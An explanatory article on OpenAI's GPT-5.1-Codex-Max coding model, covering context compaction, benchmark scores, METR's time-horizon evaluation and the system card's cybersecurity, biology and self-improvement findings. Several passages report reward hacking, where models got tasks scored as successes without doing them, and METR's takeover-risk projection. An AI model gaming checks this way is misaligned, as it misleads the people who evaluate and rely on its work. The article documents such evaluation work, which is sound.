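# GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: OpenAI's November 2025 model for long coding tasks

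## What GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is and how compaction works

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a language model for programming that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. It works inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent, which gives a model access to a user's files and command line so that it can write code, run it and fix what fails. The model's distinguishing feature at launch was compaction, which replaces the long record of a session with a shorter one whenever the record is about to exceed what the model can take in. This allows a single job to go on for hours. OpenAI's launch post, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), describes internal runs of more than 24 hours.

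OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in mid-September. GPT-5.1-Codex followed on 13 November, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a list of updates to its developer platform. Six days later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max replaced it as the default model in Codex. The new model was the first that OpenAI had trained to operate in Windows environments. It also added a higher top level, "xhigh" or Extra High, for reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks before it acts. OpenAI intended xhigh for tasks where a longer wait is acceptable and still recommended "medium" for daily work.

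Subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans could use the model immediately, but OpenAI added it only on 4 December to its API, which lets other programs send requests to its models. OpenAI charges for these requests by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. LLM Reference's *GPT-5.1 Codex Max*, an entry in an index of models, lists $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with a reduced rate of $0.125 per million for input that the servers have recently processed. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5-Codex* lists the same three prices for the September model.

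GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was available for less than a year. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI retiring older models in Codex from 14th April* (2026) reported that Codex would drop the model on that date for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, and Vaughan's *The Codex Model Sunset* (2026) lists the removal as complete. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 July 2026 as the date the model was removed from the API and names gpt-5.6-sol as the substitute. OpenAI had given notice on 22 April, one day more than the three months it promises users of its specialised models.

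### Why a session outgrows the model

Every language model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both the prompt and the output. Coding agents routinely reach this limit, though an ordinary chat may never get near it.

Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer who works on Codex, explains why in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A program called the harness sends prompts to the model and runs the commands in its output. The first prompt contains the user's request, general instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to print README.md. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds both the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop continues until the model produces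 a message to the user.

Codex makes each of these requests self-contained, so the model has only what the harness resends from earlier calls. If Codex prints a 2,000-line file, every later request includes those 2,000 lines. The harness also resends each failed test log and the model's earlier reasoning. Bolin points out that one instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may be enough to fill the context window before the user types anything else.

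Each request in a session repeats the contents of the earlier ones, so the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the number of requests. OpenAI has mostly prevented a similar growth in computation through caching. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the last one, the servers can reuse the earlier computation, and the work of running the model then grows only in proportion to the length of the session. Cached tokens still take up as much room in the context window as new ones.

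### The compaction cycle

Compaction is the answer to the shortage of room. In Codex the cycle goes like this:

1. The harness checks the length of the conversation against a limit somewhat below the full window. It needs the margin because a model has to read the old history in order to shorten it, so the history must still fit.
2. When the conversation passes the limit, compaction starts. This can happen in the middle of a job. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Context Compaction*, Codex then waits until the model has the results of its outstanding tool calls, compacts, and puts the user's pending request back into the shortened context.
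3. A shorter list of items replaces the history.
4. The model carries on from that list, with most of its window free again.
5. New commands and outputs pile up until they reach the limit, and the cycle repeats until the job ends.

A 24-hour run would be impossible without the mid-job trigger, because nobody is there to type the next message. In each compaction pass, a model must read the whole history again and write the replacement. The rewritten history no longer matches the cache, so the next call is billed at the full rate for the part that changed.

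Koog's *GPT5_1CodexMax*, a reference page for a programming toolkit, lists a 400,000-token window and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for the model, the same figures OpenAI gives for GPT-5-Codex. CloudPrice's *GPT-5.1-codex-max* lists a window of 272,000 tokens, which is what remains of 400,000 after setting aside 128,000 for output. Ten windows of 272,000 input tokens come to about 2.7 million.

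That total is a maximum, because compaction starts before the window is full and every window after the first opens with material carried over from the one before. If the limit is L tokens and c tokens carry over each time, n windows take in L + (n − 1)(L − c) tokens of new material. For example, if L is 200,000, the value in a code sample in OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction*, and c is 20,000, a number chosen only for illustration, ten windows hold 1.82 million tokens of new material. OpenAI advertised coherent work over "millions of tokens in a single task", which means at least two million. Even at the maximum total described above, two million tokens would take eight windows and therefore seven compactions.

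### From a written summary to an encrypted item

OpenAI has used two methods for making the shorter list. The older one is a written summary, introduced in 2025 through the command /compact. NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.11.0* lists the command among the changes in version 0.11.0 of the Codex command-line program. When the user typed it, the harness sent the model the whole conversation with instructions to summarise it, and the summary became the first message of a new conversation. By October 2025 Codex was also doing this automatically. The summary is ordinary text, but the model can no longer see anything the summary leaves out.

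The newer method runs on OpenAI's servers. The harness sends the full history to the API address /responses/compact and gets back a list to use in its place. According to *Compact conversation*, OpenAI's reference page for that address, the list contains all the user's messages followed by a single compaction item. In *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes documentation saying that the user's messages stay word for word and that the compaction item replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. OpenAI encrypts the item, so Codex can store it and send it back, but neither Codex nor the user can read it.

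What the item contains is not public. OpenAI's wording is that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, which could describe anything from an ordinary summary under encryption to some numerical internal state. There is one clue. The sample response on the reference page records 139 input tokens and 438 output tokens for the pass, 64 of them reasoning, so a model apparently generates new tokens to make the item. That fits a hidden written summary, though it hardly proves one. (The sample conversation was so short that compaction may well have made it longer.)

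Because compaction keeps the user's messages, the original instructions stay intact however many times the session compacts. Anything the user pasted in also stays at full length, so the saving depends on what fills the window. In another forum thread, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is now available in the API*, a poster who seems to be on OpenAI's staff promised far fewer tokens, assuming that replies and tool calls had taken up most of the space. That is a fair assumption for a long agent run.

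It is not clear which method GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used at launch. *Commit graph*, a mirror of the log of changes to Codex's code, shows that the code had both by then. The developer jif-oai merged a feature titled "remote compaction" on 18 November, the day before the launch, and a fix to "local compaction" a few hours later. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have built the server method for this model, but neither entry gives the default, and a merged feature can stay switched off for weeks. OpenAI opened /responses/compact to outside developers only on 11 December, three weeks after the launch. In January 2026, Bolin wrote that Codex used the server method automatically. sam-saffron-jarvis (2026), in *Codex Compression (Compaction)*, an analysis of the code from March, found that the local method was still there for other companies' models.

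### What was new about it

OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max its first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". On launch day, Willison's blog post *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* reported a lot of confusion on Hacker News about what this meant. Claude Code, Anthropic's rival agent, already summarised earlier turns when its context ran out, and Willison asked whether the new model was just better at it. Codex itself had also been compacting sessions automatically since October at the latest.

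Compaction itself was not new, so any novelty lay in the training. A model trained on tasks interrupted by compaction might learn what to keep and how to resume work from a condensed record. This is a plausible reading of "natively trained", but OpenAI has not published the training method. The launch post does not describe the training tasks, what was rewarded or how many context windows a training run spanned. It also gives no score with compaction switched off, which would have been the simplest way to show how much compaction helped.

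In the forum thread on the API release, a developer asked how compaction relates to truncation, an older option in the API. The apparent staff member explained that truncation just evicts the oldest context, "in a not very smart way", while compaction carries the earlier state forward in fewer tokens. This is the nearest thing to a staff reply on how OpenAI's compaction differs from Anthropic's, but it doesn't compare the two.

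Another user in the thread concluded that because the compaction service accepts a variety of models, it probably relies on prompting and involves no special training. The service does accept many models. The reference page now lists more than a hundred model names, and a developer in the other thread ran the service with gpt-5-mini. But the conclusion does not quite follow, because even if any model can produce a compacted history, training may make some much better than others at resuming work from one. OpenAI later listed "native compaction" among the things that the successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, did better. That suggests the company sees it as a skill that varies between models, though a product announcement is weak evidence for how much it varies.

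### Where it loses information

Less than three weeks before the launch, OpenAI had published evidence that compaction hurt Codex's performance. Users had been complaining since mid-September that Codex was getting worse, and a group of OpenAI engineers spent a week looking for the cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported several small problems rather than one large one. One of them was compaction, which a growing share of sessions used. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose.

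The report gives neither the size of the drop nor the design of the evaluations, which limits what anyone can conclude. Sessions that compact many times are also long, often with hard tasks, and a model might do worse on those anyway. But the team evidently thought compaction was partly to blame, because it changed the process, singling out recursive summaries as the problem. The second time a session compacts, the text to summarise already includes the first summary, and the third time it includes a summary of that summary. A detail left out of one summary is missing from later ones, and an error in an early summary is carried forward as fact. The team did not explain how its change avoids this, but it also added a warning to Codex: "Long conversations and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate."

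All of this concerned earlier models and the written summary, so it does not show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the same weakness. Still, it is awkward that on 19 November OpenAI was promoting runs of a day or more with repeated compactions, when the advice to users on 31 October was to keep conversations small and start new ones when possible. The new training and the repaired method may have removed most of the problem, but readers can't tell from the launch post because it does not repeat the October evaluations on the new model.

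The encrypted item preserves the user's instructions but makes other losses harder to see. File contents and test logs may be lost, but an agent can usually reopen the file or rerun the test. Its reasoning is harder to recover, such as why it abandoned an approach two hours earlier or which causes of a bug it had ruled out. Unless the agent wrote these things down, they exist only in the item, which users can't read. Developers in the forum thread about response IDs complained about this and about lock-in. One suggested sending only the oldest turns for compaction, to limit the damage. Another asked about something that only the encrypted item could have held and got a completely accurate answer. One success in one conversation is weak evidence, but it indicates that details can survive compaction.

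In 2026, users had mixed experiences with compaction, mostly on later models. One reported that Codex could never retrieve anything from before a compaction without going back to the saved transcript. Others complained that they could not turn off automatic compaction or restore the conversation from before it. In the worst case they described, the agent gets stuck in a loop where it reads a large codebase, nearly fills its window, compacts, loses what it read and starts reading again. Setting the limit closer to the full window delays this but does not prevent it. Some users had far less trouble, and they commonly had the agent write its plans and decisions to files as it worked, so that compaction would not affect them. One, who used a different harness, had taken several sessions through more than ten compactions each this way, occasionally reminding the agent to check its notes.

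## Coding scores, METR's measurement, and reactions

### OpenAI's three benchmarks

OpenAI published three coding scores with the model, each beside a score for GPT-5.1-Codex, the version it replaced.

| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex (high) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (xhigh) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% | 77.9% | 4.2 |
| SWE-Lancer IC SWE | 66.3% | 79.9% | 13.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% | 58.1% | 5.3 |

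SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the rules. The model gets the text of a bug report or request, along with the code from before the fix, and has to write a change without seeing the tests. The change must pass all the tests, including some that fail on the old code and others that check that nothing else has broken.

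SWE-Lancer takes its problems from paid freelance jobs on Upwork. In the "IC SWE" (individual contributor, software engineer) part, the model writes the code itself, and automated tests operate the application the way a user would. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives a model a command line and tasks such as building a program from source or setting up a server.

In the two columns, GPT-5.1-Codex ran at "high" reasoning effort and the new model at "xhigh", so some of each gap may come from longer thinking. For SWE-bench Verified, Willison also quotes OpenAI's score for the new model at high, 76.5%. At equal effort, the gain was 2.8 points, or 14 problems out of 500, and xhigh added the other 1.4 points. The resulting 77.9% put the new model 0.7 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but at high it would have been 0.7 points behind. Its lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was clearer, at 58.1% against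 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out the day before the new model.

The launch post gives no score at the high setting for the other two tests, so outsiders can't split the 13.6-point jump on SWE-Lancer in the same way. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran its evaluations with compaction enabled, which may be another difference between the columns. But fixing one issue in one project probably doesn't fill a context window often, so compaction is unlikely to explain much of the SWE-bench result.

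OpenAI also reported that the new model beat GPT-5.1-Codex on SWE-bench Verified, with both at medium effort, while using 30% fewer thinking tokens, the ones a model generates as it reasons. In the launch thread on Hacker News, a poster from OpenAI extended the claim to "across many tasks", but the published figure covers one test at one setting. It also doesn't mean a 30% lower bill, since users pay for input and visible output too.

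SWE-bench Verified has since lost most of its usefulness, and OpenAI itself argued against it in February 2026. The company's reviewers audited 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full benchmark. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for unrequested features. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed about 22% of the benchmark, so faulty problems may account for a good part of its failures.

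The other fault was contamination. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes, so its training data must have included them. OpenAI ran this check on GPT-5.2 but not on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Still, a gain of 14 problems is small enough that a little memorisation could produce it. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and the research group Epoch AI now labels its benchmark page *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

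### Running time and task length

OpenAI's claim that the model had worked for more than 24 hours in internal runs drew the most attention. According to OpenAI, the model fixed test failures during these runs and eventually delivered a successful result. The post does not give the tasks, the number of such runs or how many failed.

A long run also doesn't show that a task is hard. On Hacker News, a user called CuriouslyC described getting an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to run for more than six hours by having it watch a project's automated tests and keep making changes until they passed. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without help, estimated that Sonnet 4 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 75 minutes. Another Hacker News user, tunesmith, had never found a task that took Codex more than about 25 minutes, and had trouble imagining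 one.

METR's figure is a time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent well under an hour. A 24-hour run could be an enormous job or a slow loop of failed attempts. OpenAI's claim is evidence that the model can keep going, but it gives little indication of how difficult the work was.

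### METR's measurement

METR tested the model before release and published the results in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025). Its suite had 170 tasks, from software actions that take seconds to AI research problems that take a working day. For most of them METR knew how long a person needs, because it had paid contractors to do them. It then fitted a curve to the model's successes and failures. METR (2026), in a later post on its modelling choices, gives a formula that amounts to this:

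p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 80%.

METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Its estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for GPT-5. These intervals are wide, but most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks in the suite, which affects all models similarly. The comparison with GPT-5 is therefore more reliable than either estimate alone, and it suggests a mild improvement.

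METR also tried two projects that it thinks would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells you when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game written to a specification. It ran five attempts at each, two with the final model and three with an earlier version. All ten failed, though one stargazing attempt got notably further than GPT-5 had. These results are roughly consistent with the curve. The two horizons imply a β of roughly 0.8 and a 16% chance of success on a 20-hour task, so ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in six, though attempts at the same project aren't really independent.

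Some of the successes were reward hacking, in which the model gets a task scored as a success without doing what was required. METR had GPT-5 screen 385 runs on the longer tasks. GPT-5 flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14, which METR marked as failures. If METR had counted them as successes, the horizon would have been about 3 hours 48 minutes. These 14 runs, 4% of those screened, can change the result by an hour because the suite had few long tasks, so each success on one has a large effect.

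Leaving out seven tasks that METR judged faulty raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and also counting the cheating as success raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. GPT-5's figure rose by the same 28% when the seven tasks were left out, so the model's lead over GPT-5 stayed about the same.

METR had little time to test the model. It first got access on 4 November and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test, and METR collected its main results after that warning. METR also did not verify some of the assurances it relied on from OpenAI, including that OpenAI had not suppressed relevant capabilities in the model.

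OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

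### Tests with compaction

METR's figure of 2 hours 42 minutes came from its own standard harness. METR also tried Codex itself and a simple harness with automatic compaction, but both appeared to do worse. With Codex, the estimated 50% horizon was below an hour.

This is the opposite of what OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI trained the model for Codex and for compaction, but the model seemed to do better without either. METR calls the findings preliminary and could not run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks. It suspected that Codex suits a slightly different way of working, and it had refined its compaction harness far less than its standard one.

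There are other reasons to be careful. METR sent its preliminary report four days before "remote compaction" entered Codex's public code, so its Codex runs may have used the older written summaries. Few tasks in the suite were also long enough to need many context windows, because only 14 of the 170 take people eight hours or more. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

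A February 2026 follow-up makes the poor Codex result look less like a fluke, but also less dramatic. METR (2026) compared GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same models in METR's own harnesses. Codex beat METR's harnesses in 14.5% of the resampled datasets and Claude Code did so in 50.7%, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present, which fits METR's guess about different ways of working. METR also had to re-score some correct answers that its scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. If similar faults affected the November runs, the figure below an hour is too low.

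The follow-up did not include GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's results are a reason to doubt that compaction raised the model's scores on tasks of a few hours, but they can't show whether compaction helps on a job that runs all day.

### Developers' reactions

The Hacker News thread drew 319 comments, many about Codex in general. In the most careful comparison, a developer named boole1854 asked both the new model and Gemini 3 Pro to plan a new feature and then build it. The developer and both models judged the results, and all three preferred Codex's work on both tasks. Gemini invented database columns and skipped parts of the plan, although its code was more readable and it handled one financial calculation better.

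Others were less happy. The user robotswantdata found that the model needed much more guidance in a very large codebase, but thought its plans were better. A developer said in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that they had gone back to GPT-5.1-Codex because the new model corrupted files with accented characters.

Some objected to the emphasis on long runs. taurath wrote that a model that works unsupervised "is not a partner to me". Jaiden333, a startup founder, wanted better 150-line changes and had no use for 24 hours of coding. rolisz accepted an invitation to try the model on the web and, after five minutes, got a message that it had run out of time and changed nothing.

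Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, saw almost no spontaneous reaction to the model, so he asked his readers for their opinions. Some really liked it and others were unimpressed. He judged it a modest upgrade, which is close to what METR's comparison with GPT-5 suggests.

### Forecasts and later measurements

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the highest time horizon METR had published until December, when METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 five days after OpenAI released its model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizon at the stricter 80% success rate as 27 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

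Forecasters compared the November result with AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. When the researcher Samuel Albanie added the model to a graph of the scenario, it fell well below the accelerating curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own timeline as "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The 18% gain over GPT-5 in three and a half months fits that view, since it would mean a doubling time of more than a year. But two noisy measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and METR considered the result on trend, between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, shortened its timelines.

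METR made its own projection of the upper limit on the time horizon OpenAI's models might reach within six months. It resampled its data many times, and each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR then projected each horizon forward at its growth rate, starting 60 days before the release in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model then. The 97.5th percentile of the results was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other methods would give less than 20 hours.

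Even at that level, METR thought an AI was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or to be able to acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. It argued that a tenfold speed-up needs nearly full automation, because just reviewing and correcting an AI's code often takes more than a tenth of the time a person would take to write it. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's agents over the next six months was very low, provided no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend.

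The projection is hard to check because METR changed its task suite in January. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Recent models have higher figures on the revised suite. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. The January tables list GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only on the old suite, at 173 minutes. In March METR also fixed a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

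Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the corrected figures on the revised suite, which METR considers reliable up to 16 hours. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had a horizon of about 5.7 hours, well under that limit even though GPT-5 had scored higher on the revised suite than on the earlier one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17.4 hours in April, beyond the 16-hour limit.

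So the OpenAI models that METR measured in those months did not exceed the ceiling, though GPT-5.5 was not among them. The ceiling would have been too low for the industry as a whole, which METR had not tried to forecast. Unreleased models cast more doubt on the ceiling. According to Metavert, METR judged that the companies' best internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more by February or March.

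By the summer, cheating had made such comparisons nearly impossible. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the difference had been about an hour. METR does not consider any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

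## What the system card concluded on cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Part of it covers whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for judging this. It deals only with "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas under the framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

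Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing risk. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

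OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, as the company had treated GPT-5. It put the model below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The model was OpenAI's most capable yet in cybersecurity, and the company expected models to cross the High threshold in that area "in the near future".

### OpenAI's three hacking tests

A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI looked at past incidents that had done severe harm, concluded that each took three skills, and chose three tests to match. The skills were finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently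 enough to scale up or stay hidden.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI counted only challenges it rated professional level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports a score of 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, up from 27% for GPT-5 three months earlier. GPT-5-Codex had scored 50%. The scoring is generous because a model needs only one success in 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 72%. The test therefore measures what a model can do at its best and is a poor guide to its reliability.

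CVE-Bench is a stricter test that uses real flaws in web applications and measures the success rate on a single attempt. The model gets a general description of its task, but isn't given the application's source code or told what the flaw is. It scored 80%, up from 53%. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble moving the others to its own systems.

For the third test, Cyber Range, OpenAI built simulated computer networks and gave the model an attacker's objective. The model had to plan the operation, find weaknesses and combine them, with 16 attempts at each scenario. It passed six of eight scenarios, partly passed one and failed one, not counting a ninth that OpenAI listed but had removed from the suite. On the four scenarios that also had results for earlier models, GPT-5 passed none, GPT-5.1 one, GPT-5-Codex two and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all four.

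The model failed the most complex scenario, which required it to keep control of a machine over an unstable connection. In the scenario it partially passed, it reached the goal through a misconfiguration that OpenAI had left by accident.

### Why strong scores did not mean High

OpenAI called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, so a poor result on any one of them rules it out.

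The reasons mostly concern how realistic the tests are. Capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills along predefined paths, and a real campaign needs much more. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws tend to matter less than flaws in an operating system. Cyber Range has no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack. Its networks also contain less clutter than real ones, so the right path is easier to find.

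OpenAI also said that the model had not reached its thresholds on capture-the-flag or CVE-Bench, though it did not say what scores would have been enough. Its main argument was that the model was not consistent enough, because even occasional mistakes are incompatible with attacks at the scale that defines High. The model's 80% score on CVE-Bench means that one attempt in five failed, on flaws that OpenAI's own experts considered relatively straightforward.

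Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought a model that excels at every test should count as at least High, and that OpenAI needed harder tests if it thought otherwise. He also wanted the partial pass to get full credit, since a model that finds an unintended way in is no less worrying. He has a good case on this second point, because real attackers also depend on mistakes.

The Safety Advisory Group agreed with him about the difficulty of the tests. It recommended against classifying the model as High, but advised OpenAI to make its cyber tests harder and invest faster in safeguards. It also wanted OpenAI to keep making sure that outside testers were drawing out the model's full abilities, and to consider routes to cyber harm beyond the two in the framework.

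### Irregular's outside test

Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, tried the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 41 challenges and found it no better than GPT-5.

| Difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Total | 29 of 41 | 26 of 41 |

Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and found no sign that it could automate attacks of the kind the High threshold describes. This supports OpenAI's verdict that the model falls below that threshold, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, in which the model did far better than GPT-5.

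OpenAI said compaction was a main reason for the gains. Attackers try many approaches, and their commands can print long logs that quickly fill a context window. In its own runs, OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows. Irregular's harness supported compaction, but Irregular had too little time to experiment with it much, and OpenAI said fuller use might have raised the scores.

This could explain why Irregular saw no improvement, but not why the newer model did slightly worse than GPT-5, although a gap of three challenges may well be chance. Mowshowitz found it "bizarre" that OpenAI hadn't commented on the decline. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, thought the company's recent system cards seemed rushed, and hoped the board's safety committee was asking why Irregular couldn't have had a few more days to try compaction. OpenAI could also have repeated its own tests with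 a single context window, but the card includes no such comparison.

A month later, Irregular tested the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, with automatic compaction switched on. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives average success rates of 79% on simulated network attacks, 80% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 49% on evading detection. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had averaged 37%, 41% and 43%, even though its set included the easy challenges, which Irregular left out for GPT-5.2-Codex. The first two increases are consistent with compaction mattering a great deal, but the model had also changed, so they don't show how much of the gain came from compaction.

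Irregular's next round of tests complicates these findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86%, 72% and 53% when run in Codex with compaction every 100,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general model that Irregular ran in its own harness, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. The Codex model therefore scored no higher on any of the three, even with compaction. OpenAI does not say whether Irregular's harness also compacts.

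### Biology and chemistry

A model is classified as High in this area if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help to a "novice" (someone with basic technical training) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI kept the safeguards it had introduced for GPT-5, so the new test results could have changed the classification only if they pointed to Critical. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without people.

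Four of the five tests compare models with scientists, mostly on working out why a laboratory procedure went wrong.

| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | Above the baseline | 22.1% (median) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Below both baselines | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 77% | 80% (consensus) |
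| TroubleshootingBench | 40%, counting refusals as successes | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

The two tests in the lower half of the table are more informative because their questions are not online, so a model can't have memorised the answers. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and made three questions from each. The human comparison is weaker because it is based on 12 experts. On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the highest score of any model OpenAI compared, and it would have outscored the experts if refusals had counted as successes.

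The fifth test consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the model refused every one. Brundage objected that this result is not very informative. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could answer, and a user who gets around the refusals may still get the information. He wanted OpenAI to go back to publishing results for "helpful-only" models, versions that don't refuse, so that outsiders could follow how fast the underlying capabilities were improving.

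OpenAI later explained that when it decides internally whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, which keeps them from hiding a dangerous ability. But a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score whatever it knows, so Brundage's complaint still applies to that test.

### AI self-improvement

OpenAI defines High capability in AI self-improvement as having the same effect as giving every one of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

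GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored higher than any previous OpenAI model on several of the tests. In PaperBench, a model tries to reproduce AI research papers from scratch, writing the code and running the experiments. The new model scored 40% on a set of ten papers, against 34% for GPT-5.1 and 24% for GPT-5. In MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, it earned at least a bronze medal in 17% of 30 competitions, against 12% for GPT-5.1 and 8% for GPT-5. It also reproduced 53% of a set of code changes by OpenAI's own staff, up from 45%, and its SWE-Lancer score rose. OpenAI described the improvement across these tests as modest and said that the model did not meet its High thresholds. METR's time-horizon measurement supported this assessment.

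The most discussed result was a rise from 2% for GPT-5 to 8% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model has to work out the cause of each problem, such as a strange measurement during training, from the code and records of the time.

Mowshowitz called this "a really big deal". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, found it very notable because the problems are so hard and so close to real AI research, and took it as a sign of more to come. OpenAI reported "meaningful gains" on this test.

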